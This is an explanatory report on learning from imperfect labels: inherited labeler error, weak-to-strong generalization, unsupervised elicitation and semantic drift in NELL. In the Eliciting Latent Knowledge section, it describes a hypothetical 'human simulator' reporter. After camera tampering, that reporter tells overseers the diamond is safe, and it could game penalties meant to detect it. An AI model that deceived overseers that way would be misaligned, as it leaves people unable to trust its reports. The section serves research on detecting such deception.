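| **Set A, average** | **5** | | **3** |
| Set B, less accurate | 8 | Yes | 2 + 8 = 10 |
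| Set B, more accurate | 2 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| **Set B, average** | **5** | | **6** |

Training on pseudo-labels helps on average in set A but hurts in set B. In set A, the labeler with four times the error produces the better student, so a company that compares labelers only by accuracy could choose the one that produces the worse student.

Any student built on a language model can almost certainly represent the rule "curt means disrespectful", so the student keeps it. A more capable student isn't automatically safer, because if it can represent everything a weaker student can and more, its floor A is the same or lower but it keeps at least as much of the labeler's error. A student that could represent every function would reproduce the labeler exactly.

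Burns and colleagues made the labeler easy to copy by adding its answer to every prompt. On the original tasks, students closed about 20% of the performance gap between the labeler and a student trained on true labels. With the answer in the prompt, they closed only 0.2%. Adding a training term that favors confident answers raised the share closed to about 80% on the original tasks, but to only about 5% on average with the answer in the prompt, and results varied widely between tasks.

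Combining several labelers may not help. Suppose two labelers share an error of size 1 that the student can represent. Each also has an error of size 1 that the student cannot represent, and these two errors point in opposite directions. Each labeler has a squared error of 2, and averaging their labels cuts this to 1. The student's risk doesn't change, because averaging removes only the error that the student would have filtered out. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

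The simple sum holds only for least-squares students. Many training methods also shrink a model's answers toward zero, which can cancel a labeler's error or introduce an error where the label was correct. For example, if the truth is 1 and the student outputs half of whatever label it is trained on, a label of 2 leads it to the correct answer, while the correct label of 1 leads it to answer 0.5.

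All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data, and its theory covers fine-tuning a whole network only when it behaves almost linearly. The formula explains why accuracy is a poor guide to a labeler's value, but it doesn't show how poor for real language models.

### An error that every labeler shares

Li and Cai proved that neither comparing several labelers nor collecting more unlabeled messages can reveal a systematic error that all the labelers share. Each labeler's output is the truth plus its own error. If any function h is added to the truth and subtracted from every labeler's error, the outputs stay the same, and so do the messages, the students and all the disagreements among the models. A test that uses only these things therefore gives the same result in both cases.

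If one group of users finds blunt messages friendly and another finds them rude, a dozen labelers that all mark blunt messages as disrespectful will be wrong about the first group and right about the second. The company would have the same million messages and twelve million pseudo-labels in either case, so it couldn't use them to tell whether the labelers were right. Disagreements between labelers show only how their errors differ, so they can't reveal an error that all the labelers share.

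The missing information can determine whether training on a labeler's labels helps or harms. Li and Cai constructed two worlds with the same data and labelers but opposite truths. In one, a labeler has a squared error of 3.25 and the student trained on its labels has 4.25, so training does harm. In the other, the same labeler has a squared error of 11.25 and its student 8.25, so training helps. Any method of judging whether training helped without true labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Telling the worlds apart requires outside information, such as audit labels or reliable knowledge of how the labelers' errors arose.

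### When random error becomes systematic

Errors that are random at one stage can become systematic at the next. Suppose a tired employee mislabels a few of the 500 seed messages at random. The labeler fits those mistakes along with the correct labels and ends up slightly skewed. Another seed set would have produced a different skew, but the company has only one labeler, and it applies the same skew to all 1,000,000 messages, so the student's training data contains a systematic error.

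Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, worked out which of these errors pass to the student as training proceeds. They studied linear models trained in many small steps, which learn quickly along directions in which the data vary strongly and slowly along the others. The student copies the labeler's error in full along the directions it has learned, and picks up only a small fraction of it along the rest.

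The student's own fitting error shrinks toward zero as the number of pseudo-labels grows, but errors from the labeler's limits remain. If the labeler can't represent some part of the truth, a student that could have represented it learns to leave it out. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student still does worse than it would if trained on true labels, by an amount that depends only on the size of the missing part.

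Wu and colleagues also proved that a student beats its labeler once it has enough pseudo-labels, assuming that neither model has blind spots and that the truth lies in a few strong directions. All of the labeler's error then comes from its limited, noisy training data, and the student filters much of it out. But the student can train for too long, because it copies all of the labeler's error in each direction it learns and less of the error in directions it has not learned yet. This is why accuracy peaked partway through training in the simulations.

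Stopping training early therefore protects a student mainly from errors in weak directions. It probably wouldn't help much with errors on blunt messages, because bluntness is a prominent feature of a text and a student is likely to learn it early.

### Different shares of a minority group

A labeler can also go wrong by relying on a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model may learn to identify the animal by its background. It then does worse on the minority of pictures with an unusual background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the proportion of such minority examples differs between the seed set and the unlabeled data.

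Their formulas are simplest when the labeler and the student represent the groups in unrelated ways and pseudo-labels are unlimited:

labeler's error = K × (p + (t − s)² × D)

student's error = K × (1 + (u − s)² × D).

The minority's share is s in the seed set, u in the unlabeled data and t in the test data. D measures how far apart the two groups are. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the number of group-related features the labeler uses. K depends on the noise in the seed labels and falls as the seed set grows.

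When s = 40%, t = 50%, p = 2 and D = 20, the labeler's error is 2.2K. If the unlabeled data also contain 40% minority examples, the student's error is 1.0K. If they contain 10%, it is 2.8K, which is worse than the labeler's, and adding pseudo-labels will not lower it. In this simple case, the student averages the labeler's group-dependent errors over the unlabeled data, and that average tends to be smallest when their mix of groups matches the one the labeler trained on.

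Liu, Dong and Lei checked this on four image datasets with five pretrained vision models, training only each model's final layer. In Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and BG-COCO (a set of cats and dogs that they assembled), the misleading feature is the background. In BFFHQ, a set of portraits, age and gender are correlated. The minority made up 5% or less of the original training data in each dataset.

When the seed set was evenly balanced, students gained more over their labelers as the unlabeled data approached an even balance. Students trained from a seed set with its original imbalance improved on their labelers if the unlabeled data were equally imbalanced, but this gain shrank as the unlabeled data became more balanced. Because the labeler stayed the same as the unlabeled data changed, a smaller gain meant a less accurate student. Adding unlabeled examples of a rare group without adding seed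 judgments could therefore make the student worse.

The remedy that Liu, Dong and Lei propose needs no information about who belongs to which group. After the usual training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on their pseudo-labels with a more forgiving loss,

loss = (1 − P^q) / q.

P is the probability that the student assigns to the pseudo-label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the new loss becomes the ordinary loss, −log P. If the student assigns a pseudo-label a probability of 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q at 0.5 is 1.8. Training with the new loss therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels to which it assigns a low probability.

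The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, each of which tested one pair of models on one dataset with either the seed set or the unlabeled data imbalanced. The average improvements, relative to the ordinary student, were:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | no defined worst group |

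Both parts of the method helped, but keeping only confident examples helped more when the seed set was imbalanced and the unlabeled data was balanced. On Waterbirds, it accounted for 4.8 percentage points of average accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the new loss. One reason is that the confident examples included fewer minority examples, so their mix was closer to the seed set's.

This remedy is unlikely to help the company in the running example. Blunt but friendly messages make up 5% of both the seed set and the large dataset, so there is no mismatch to correct. The student's confidence on these messages would be only about 60%, so the selection would probably drop them. Retraining on the rest would then give the student no correct labels for blunt but friendly messages.

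### Confirmation bias

In self-training, a model can also reinforce its own mistakes during a single training run. Training on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, makes it more confident in them whether they are right or wrong, and this confidence makes its mistakes harder to correct later. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels "confirmation bias".

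On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, a model trained with 4,000 true labels and simple pseudo-labeling misclassified 11.4% and 48.5% of validation images. Adding mixup reduced the error rates to 7.2% and 41.8%. Mixup blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion, which makes a model less confident.

With only 500 true labels on CIFAR-10, mixup still left an error rate of 32.1%. Part of the trouble is the balance between true labels and pseudo-labels in the quantity that training minimizes:

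total loss = (number of true labels × average loss on them) + (number of pseudo-labels × average loss on them).

When true labels are rare, training rewards the model far more for agreeing with its own predictions than for fitting the true labels. With 500 true labels and batches of 100 images, each batch contains only about one true label. Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of true labels per batch, repeating them as often as necessary. If the company in the running example mixed its 500 seed judgments with 1,000,000 pseudo-labels, only about one in 20 batches of 100 would contain a human judgment. Repeating the seed judgments would correct that imbalance, but it would not add to the roughly 25 blunt messages in the seed set, and it would also repeat any errors caused by a wrong definition in the guidelines.

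*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) used the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training to gauge confirmation bias, and found that the bias was worse with fewer true labels. Better pseudo-labels early in training improved the final model, and most of the overfitting to wrong labels may happen at that stage.

Many self-training methods add pseudo-labels gradually, beginning with those the model is most confident about. Rodemann, Goschenhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection*, point out that a model that has overfitted a small seed set can be confidently wrong, so this order may favor its worst mistakes. Their alternative prefers pseudo-labels that are plausible under many versions of the model that fit the seed set, instead of relying on the single best-fitting version. In its simplest form, it ranks each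 candidate by

ℓ − ½ log |I|,

where ℓ measures how well the seed set and the new example fit the model together, and |I| measures how sharply that fit depends on the model's exact parameters. The method did better than the usual selection rules on data with many features and few labels, where overfitting is most likely. It guards against mistakes that arise because a small seed set leaves several explanations open. It cannot correct a wrong definition in the guidelines, because every version of the model that fits the seed set well will tend to share it.

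## Does a capable model learn the intended concept or the way it was labeled?

A student that trains on the company's million pseudo-labels could learn which messages disrespect users, or which messages the labeler marks as disrespectful. These two rules give the same label to 96% of the data, so high accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't show which one the student has learned. They give different labels to the blunt but friendly messages, and to any new kind of message that the labeler misjudges.

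Researchers disagree about whether a capable model tends to learn the intended concept or the way it was labeled. The hopeful view is that a large language model already has a concept close to the intended one from training on general text, so a few imperfect labels are enough to identify it. The opposing view is that human mistakes follow regular patterns, which a more capable model learns better.

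### Concepts a model already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued cautiously that a capable model might learn the intended concept. He observed that neural networks trained only to predict data often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, sometimes with a single neuron. His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no predictable effect on anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to ignore it. Wentworth thought human values were probably a similar kind of summary, and he gave a 70% chance that a broad range of predictive systems would represent them simply.

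Wentworth's main objection to his own argument was that any way of collecting labels gives only a proxy for what people value, and a student that predicts the proxy exactly scores better in training than one that holds the intended concept. For training to work, the labels have to be good enough to single out the intended concept but too noisy for the student to work out how people produced them. He warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gave training a 10–20% chance of picking out a simple representation of human values, if one exists. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

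His estimate is low because he expected most training objectives to be so far from the intended one that even a little data would expose the difference. Developers might get closer by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that behave well, but they could also keep one that only looks right.

### How the number of labels matters

A rough calculation shows why this window may close as the dataset grows. Suppose a student chooses the explanation of the pseudo-labels that takes the fewest bits to write down. Each explanation needs enough bits to specify its rule once, given the concepts the student already has, plus log₂(1/p) bits for each label, where p is the probability that the rule gave to that label.

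In the running example, a student that learns only the intended concept must treat all 40,000 wrong labels as random noise, so it needs an average of 0.24 bits to encode each label. A student that also learns the labeler's habit, and assigns a 60% probability to the label "disrespectful" on blunt messages, needs 0.13 bits, a saving of about 0.11 bits per label. If the habit takes 200 extra bits to specify, it isn't worth learning from 500 pseudo-labels, where it saves only 57 bits. It becomes worth learning at about 1,800 labels, and with a million it saves about 114,000 bits.

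The figure of 200 bits is invented, and the true number could be much lower because a language model already has a concept of curtness. Real training also doesn't minimize bits exactly. But any initial advantage of the intended concept is fixed, while the benefit of learning a systematic error grows with every label.

### Regular human mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In the calculation above, such errors take few bits to specify. He concluded that the best explanation of people's ratings also predicts their mistakes, so a model that learns the ratings faithfully gets a distorted picture of what people want. He offered no measurements, and the regularity of the mistakes probably varies a lot between concepts. Errors caused by a guideline that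 equates respect with pleasantries are much easier to predict than a tired employee's slips.

A year earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had turned a similar worry into a specific problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some of those actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. They wanted to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but people can supply training answers only for cases simple enough for them to understand.

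Two different reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator converts the system's own information into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both get a perfect score if people answered every training question correctly, but the simulator scores higher if people made mistakes, because it reproduces them. After undetectable tampering, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

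Penalizing complicated reporters may not help, because a person's picture of the world can be much simpler than the system's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. But ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. These are worst-case arguments, in which one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. They show that training doesn't guarantee a truthful reporter, without estimating how often it would produce a human simulator.

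If the first model has learned roughly what its developers meant and tends to correct mistakes, it could fix the training data for its successor, which would then start closer to the target. But a model that has learned systematic mistakes as ground truth is less likely than usual to help find them. If the company asked its student to search the dataset for errors, the student would probably approve the labels on most blunt messages. Developers could try to train a model to correct itself reliably, but they would have to supply that training data too, and it could also contain systematic errors. Self-correction therefore depends largely on whether a model that copies its labeler's mistakes has still learned some of the intended concept.

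### Small models in place of fallible people

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested the hopeful view in 2023 by letting small language models stand in for fallible people. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the result. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest.

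| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best result with added techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, including ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest labeler and largest student, with a reward for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size came in between |
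| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, with extra training on the conversations and ideally timed stopping |

Students beat their labelers in nearly every combination, which is hard to explain if they only learn to imitate. Results were weakest for the reward models in the last row, the task closest to judging harm or respect. Burns and colleagues left open why. The "true" labels in that task were also human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would be better at predicting people's choices, including any mistakes those people shared.

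Rewarding a model for making consistent predictions on original and reworded inputs did not improve results on the language tasks where the researchers tried it, although the theory of expansion suggests it should help.

Students also showed clear signs of copying their labelers' errors. A student that had learned only the true concept would agree with its labels about as often as the labeler was right, but students often agreed noticeably more often. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and about 5 on the preference task, but a developer would need true labels to identify that point.

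Yet larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Burns and colleagues cautioned that this may not hold for human labelers. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, but every large language model learns from vast amounts of human writing and may therefore predict human mistakes much more easily.

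A smaller experiment on science questions supports that caution. The researchers built a labeler from a subset of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce the labeler's answers exactly. The student barely improved on the labeler, and the result was similar when the prompt included the labeler's answers.

A student model can beat its labeler without having read human answers in advance. Language models may have already read answers to similar questions online, so the researchers repeated the test with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labeled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The better of two students trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%.

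The most direct evidence that a model can represent the correct concept despite training on flawed labels comes from its activations. Burns and colleagues froze students that had trained on flawed labels, then used true labels to fit a linear classifier to their activations. The classifier's accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models that had not trained on the task and 82% for full training on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the true concept easier to read out, even though the students' own answers repeated some of the flaws. But reading it out still required true labels, and an average over benchmarks doesn't show whether it would work for a mistake as systematic as the one on blunt messages.

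Later work has tried to predict how much of the labeler's error a student will copy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the remaining gap to labeling errors that fall where the labeler's and student's internal representations overlap. This agrees with the mathematics of inherited error, in which the student keeps whatever errors it can represent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar the labeler and student were before training, for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language benchmarks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that students gain more when the two models' knowledge is complementary, regardless of the labeler's accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the labeler's stated confidence should match its accuracy, and warns against training the student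 for too long.

### Finding a concept without labels

If a model already has the intended concept, it might not need human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method that searches for labels the model itself finds coherent. The search maximizes

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

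where α is a weight. Labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct, for example, counts as a contradiction. The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it takes an example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck early. The contradiction term is essential for some tasks, because giving every example the same label is perfectly predictable.

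The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3 models on the labels this search produced and compared them with the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Accuracy with labels from the search | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgment per example) |
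| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

People got only about 60% right on the last task, so the model had learned a distinction that its human judges mostly couldn't make. The third row needs a more careful reading because the correct answers in that test were majority votes of four people. The search came closer to the majority view than training on individual judgments did. Using a majority vote removes one person's quirks, but it would count a mistake shared by most people as correct.

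The search's accuracy also dropped only moderately when all of its initial labels were wrong. The hopeful view would predict this, since the labels seem to matter much less than the concept the model already has. The same stability would be a drawback if the first few labels were right and the model's concept was wrong. For example, if the model had learned from general text that curt messages are disrespectful, eight correct judgments of blunt but friendly ones might not correct that error.

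Wen and colleagues showed the limit of the method with an invented preference. They defined poems that mentioned the sun as better, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The search did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A company with an unusual definition of respect would face the same problem, and would need human labels or written rules to convey that definition.

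They also tried the method on a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The search labeled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and a reward model was trained on those labels. The resulting chatbot scored about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so the comparison could miss errors that both models share.

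Wen and colleagues found that models did worse with labels whose errors were placed at random than with equally accurate labels from the search. This need not contradict the idea that random errors are the harmless kind, because the models saw the labels as examples in a prompt, at most 160 of them in the preference task, so there were few labels over which random errors could cancel out. The researchers suspect that the labels from the search worked better because they matched the model's existing understanding. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which coherent labels are the ones that take the fewest bits to describe given the model's earlier training. Coherence therefore guards against overfitting a small set of human labels, but it favors the intended concept only to the extent that the earlier training did.

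### When another feature stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets on which unsupervised elicitation methods might fail. In place of the search by Wen and colleagues, they ran a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested training on easy labeled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping that what the model learned would carry over to harder ones. This resembles the first strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered for their reporter.

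In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two math solutions after the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of them at random. When that feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers argue that agreement stands out more to a language model than punctuation or tense, so methods that don't use labels are more likely to find agreement instead of correctness.

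Naming the intended concept in the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. On a set of fact-checked political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning better than by accuracy, even when prompted for accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness when prompted for explicitness. A method meant to find disrespectful messages at the company could similarly pick out rude or informal ones instead.

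Most methods also did poorly when malicious examples were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples of computer commands were safe, most methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on easy questions reached 87% with a larger model but only 67% with a smaller one. Most methods also gave answers about contested political opinions with about as much confidence as answers about math, although no answer to a contested political question is simply correct.

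Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people mainly use such methods when they have no true labels to check against. The researchers designed the datasets to be difficult, and some are unrealistic. They also used Llama 3.1 models, which are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the failure rates may not hold for newer systems. But even on the hopeful view, these results give a seed set the clear purpose of ruling out more prominent concepts that a model might otherwise choose.

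### Observations that would separate the two views

Testing the student on examples where the intended concept and the labeler's habit give different labels is more informative than measuring average accuracy, because the two rules give the same label on most examples. The company could ask the users who received 100 blunt but friendly messages whether they minded them. If few did, a student that had learned the intended concept would mark few of the messages as disrespectful, while one that had learned the labeler's habit would mark about 60 or more. If users disagree about what counts as respect, the company would have to run the comparison separately for each group.

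Whether capability helps or hurts depends on how larger student models respond to human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders label data for the strongest available models. Researchers could choose a task with known answers on which the children make regular mistakes, and train models of increasing size on the children's labels. The results would support the hopeful view if larger models copied fewer of the mistakes, as they did when small models did the labeling, and Yudkowsky's view if they copied more. Varying the number of labels would also test for Wentworth's window, because accuracy should rise while the labels help the model identify the concept and fall once it has enough of them to learn the mistakes. The human labels in the author-gender task don't settle the question, because they were right only 53.8% of the time, which is too close to guessing for them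 to contain much of a pattern.

For questions that people can't check, Christiano and colleagues describe a statistical sign that could expose a human simulator. Suppose people think the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with its camera. The vault then takes an action that, unknown to them, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The camera now shows a safe diamond about half the time, and a person who saw it would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations. On average over many cases, the simulator would report a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance of a successful defense, and only a 0.5% chance of both. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A direct translator would report 49% and 1%, with no correlation between them. Penalizing the unexplained negative correlation would favor the translator,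 unless the simulator learned to find such correlations and adjust its answers to cancel them.

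## What happens when the trained model labels the next dataset?

The company in the running example could use its student to label the next million messages, train a new student on those labels, and repeat. Mistakes that survive one round then become training data for the next. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how differently such a loop can end:

next error = a × current error + b.

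Each round multiplies the existing error by a, which can shrink or enlarge it, and adds new error b, for example because people have started writing about unfamiliar topics. The table starts from an error of 10% and sets b to 2%.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| After two rounds | 5.5% | 14% | 18.8% |
| After three rounds | 4.75% | 16% | 24.6% |
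| In the long run | settles at 4% | keeps growing | grows faster and faster |

If a is below 1, the error settles at b / (1 − a) regardless of where it started, so with a worse seed set it would only take longer to approach 4%. If a is above 1, each extra mistake in the seed set leads to a growing number of mistakes from round to round, until there are no more examples left to mislabel.

The value of a depends on much the same things as the outcome of a single round. It is below 1 if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar examples, so the student averages the mistakes away, or if people contribute enough fresh labels each round. It is above 1 if the student extends mistakes to examples that the labeler got right. The company's smoothing student did this when it marked all 50,000 blunt messages as disrespectful instead of 30,000. But if that student labels the next million messages,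 its successor will learn the same rule and make the same 50,000 mistakes, so the error rate will stay at 5%. The error rate keeps growing only if mistakes spread to other kinds of messages.

A single value of *a* also hides differences between mistakes. Suppose *b* is zero and the initial 10% error consists of 9 points of scattered mistakes, which halve each round, and 1 point of a systematic mistake, which grows by 50% each round. Total error over the next five rounds is 6%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 5.6% and 7.9%. A developer who measured only the first two rounds would conclude that the loop was working.

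### NELL and semantic drift

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that continuously read web pages, sorted phrases into categories such as cities and birds, and retrained itself on the results. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 10 to 15 examples of each of 123 categories and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport.

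Four components proposed new entries for NELL's database. One learned text patterns such as "mayor of X", one mined lists and tables on web pages, one classified phrases by their wording and spelling, and one learned rules for inferring new facts. NELL accepted a proposal if one component was more than 90% confident, or if several components agreed with less confidence. The pattern component calculated its confidence as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted patterns that had produced the phrase, so a phrase needed four patterns to be accepted without support from another component. NELL never removed an entry after accepting it.

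The researchers judged a random sample of 100 new entries from each third of the run, and 25 from each third for some individual categories.

| Iterations | New entries | Correct | Correct, cities | Correct, card games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 92% | 40% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 80% | 20% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 96% | 0% |

NELL's city category stayed largely accurate, while its card-game category filled with fragments of casino spam like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The card-game category also grew fastest when it was least accurate, adding 2,472 entries in the last third of the run compared with 584 in the first. Part of the overall decline in accuracy occurred because the easiest facts come first and later ones require more accurate methods. But Carlson and colleagues also found mistakes that led NELL to learn further mistakes. Researchers call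 this accumulation of labeling errors semantic drift.

The best-known case comes from a New York Times article that the blog Moral Machines (2010) reposted. NELL was quite accurate at identifying pies, breads and cakes as baked goods until it put "Internet cookies" in the same category. Because it had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it also labeled "files" a baked good when it read "I deleted my files". "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," said Tom Mitchell, who led the project. The wrong entry produced a wrong pattern, and the pattern brought in phrases unrelated to the original confusion, which is how *a* can exceed 1.

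Requiring components to agree did not always prevent errors. Carlson and colleagues traced how "persistent cookies" came to be labeled a baked good. Because "cookies" was already in the category, the pattern component learned "X are enabled in" and used it to propose "persistent cookies". The wording component gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". The two components agreed because both had learned from the same ambiguous entry.

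### Corrections and linked categories

An article about Carnegie Mellon University's NELL project describes how the team had to intervene, spending a few minutes every two weeks finding and correcting errors before restarting the learning. The researchers had also linked the categories from the beginning. They declared many pairs mutually exclusive, so a phrase already labeled as a city could not also be labeled as an emotion, and examples of one category served as counterexamples for the other. They also specified what kinds of things each relation could connect.

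These links were already in place during the run shown in the table, so they did not prevent the decline. They may well have slowed it, but Carlson and colleagues did not run NELL without them for comparison. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence, reviewing almost five years of operation. NELL's accuracy was well above 95% for rivers and body parts but well below 50% for machine learning authors, where many of the errors were computer scientists from other fields. The researchers expected adding a neighboring category, such as human-computer interaction authors, to help by providing counterexamples.

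By November 2014 NELL held about 89 million entries, 2 million of them with high confidence. People had reported errors 85,088 times, about once for every thousand entries. A test that ran old and new versions of the program on the same web pages showed gradual improvement. Of the program's ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, 85% were correct, the best result up to that time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 57%, which came from a random sample of everything NELL had accepted.

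The benefit of human corrections seems to have faded when people made fewer of them. NELL received 31% of all its human feedback during one stretch of 67 iterations. Its accuracy was relatively high at the end of that stretch and lower at the checks over the next several hundred iterations. Mitchell and colleagues thought the feedback had probably raised accuracy temporarily.

Some of NELL's systematic mistakes persisted despite every safeguard. From correct examples of sports positions, NELL had learned that phrases ending in "layer" belonged in that category, so it included "cloud layer", and nothing in its other categories contradicted this. Mitchell and colleagues noted that a program learning on its own can at best detect whether it is consistent, and they left open when an increase in consistency guarantees an increase in correctness.

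### A limit on drift when people keep labeling

A steady supply of human labels can put a ceiling on the drift. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that gains m human-labeled and k machine-labeled examples each round, with a new model trained on the whole dataset every time. They measured bias with a statistic such as the share of pictures labeled as showing a woman. If each newly trained model departs from its training data by at most δ on that statistic, they proved that its average departure from the original human labels is never more than

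(m + k) / m × δ.

The formula is a case of the simple recursion. Suppose the bias has grown as far as it can and settled at B. Human labels make up m of every m + k new examples and have no bias by definition, so the new data have a bias of B × k / (m + k). The next model adds at most δ to that. The bias therefore stops growing when

B = k / (m + k) × B + δ,

and solving for B gives the bound. In the terms used above, a is the machine-labeled share of the new data and b is δ. With 1,000 human and 9,000 machine labels per round, a is 0.9 and the limit is ten times δ. If each model shifts the statistic by half a percentage point, the total shift stays within five points, however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of human and machine labels, it stays within one point.

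The bound guarantees the company little. If the company collects no new human judgments after the first 500, m is zero and the formula gives no limit. If it adds 500 new judgments to every million pseudo-labels, the limit is about 2,000 times δ. The bound also measures distance from the human labels, so it does not count mistakes that people make consistently because their guidelines define respect wrongly.

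The result depends on what Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness, which means that a trained model's bias stays within δ of its training data's bias, however those data are labeled. This must hold for any labeling because later rounds train on labels that are already skewed. They also assume that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and that new examples and human labels keep coming from the same population.

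Many models do not meet the faithfulness condition. Suppose the training data include pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of these pictures are labeled "nurse". The most accurate classifier labels every new picture of this kind "nurse". If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" leaves the share unchanged but mislabels more pictures.

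A student that faithfully reproduced the company's label frequencies would avoid amplifying errors partly by giving up the ability to correct them. It would keep marking about 60% of blunt but friendly messages as disrespectful, whereas the smoothing student marks all of them. But it would also reproduce the 1% of scattered mistakes that the smoothing student removes.

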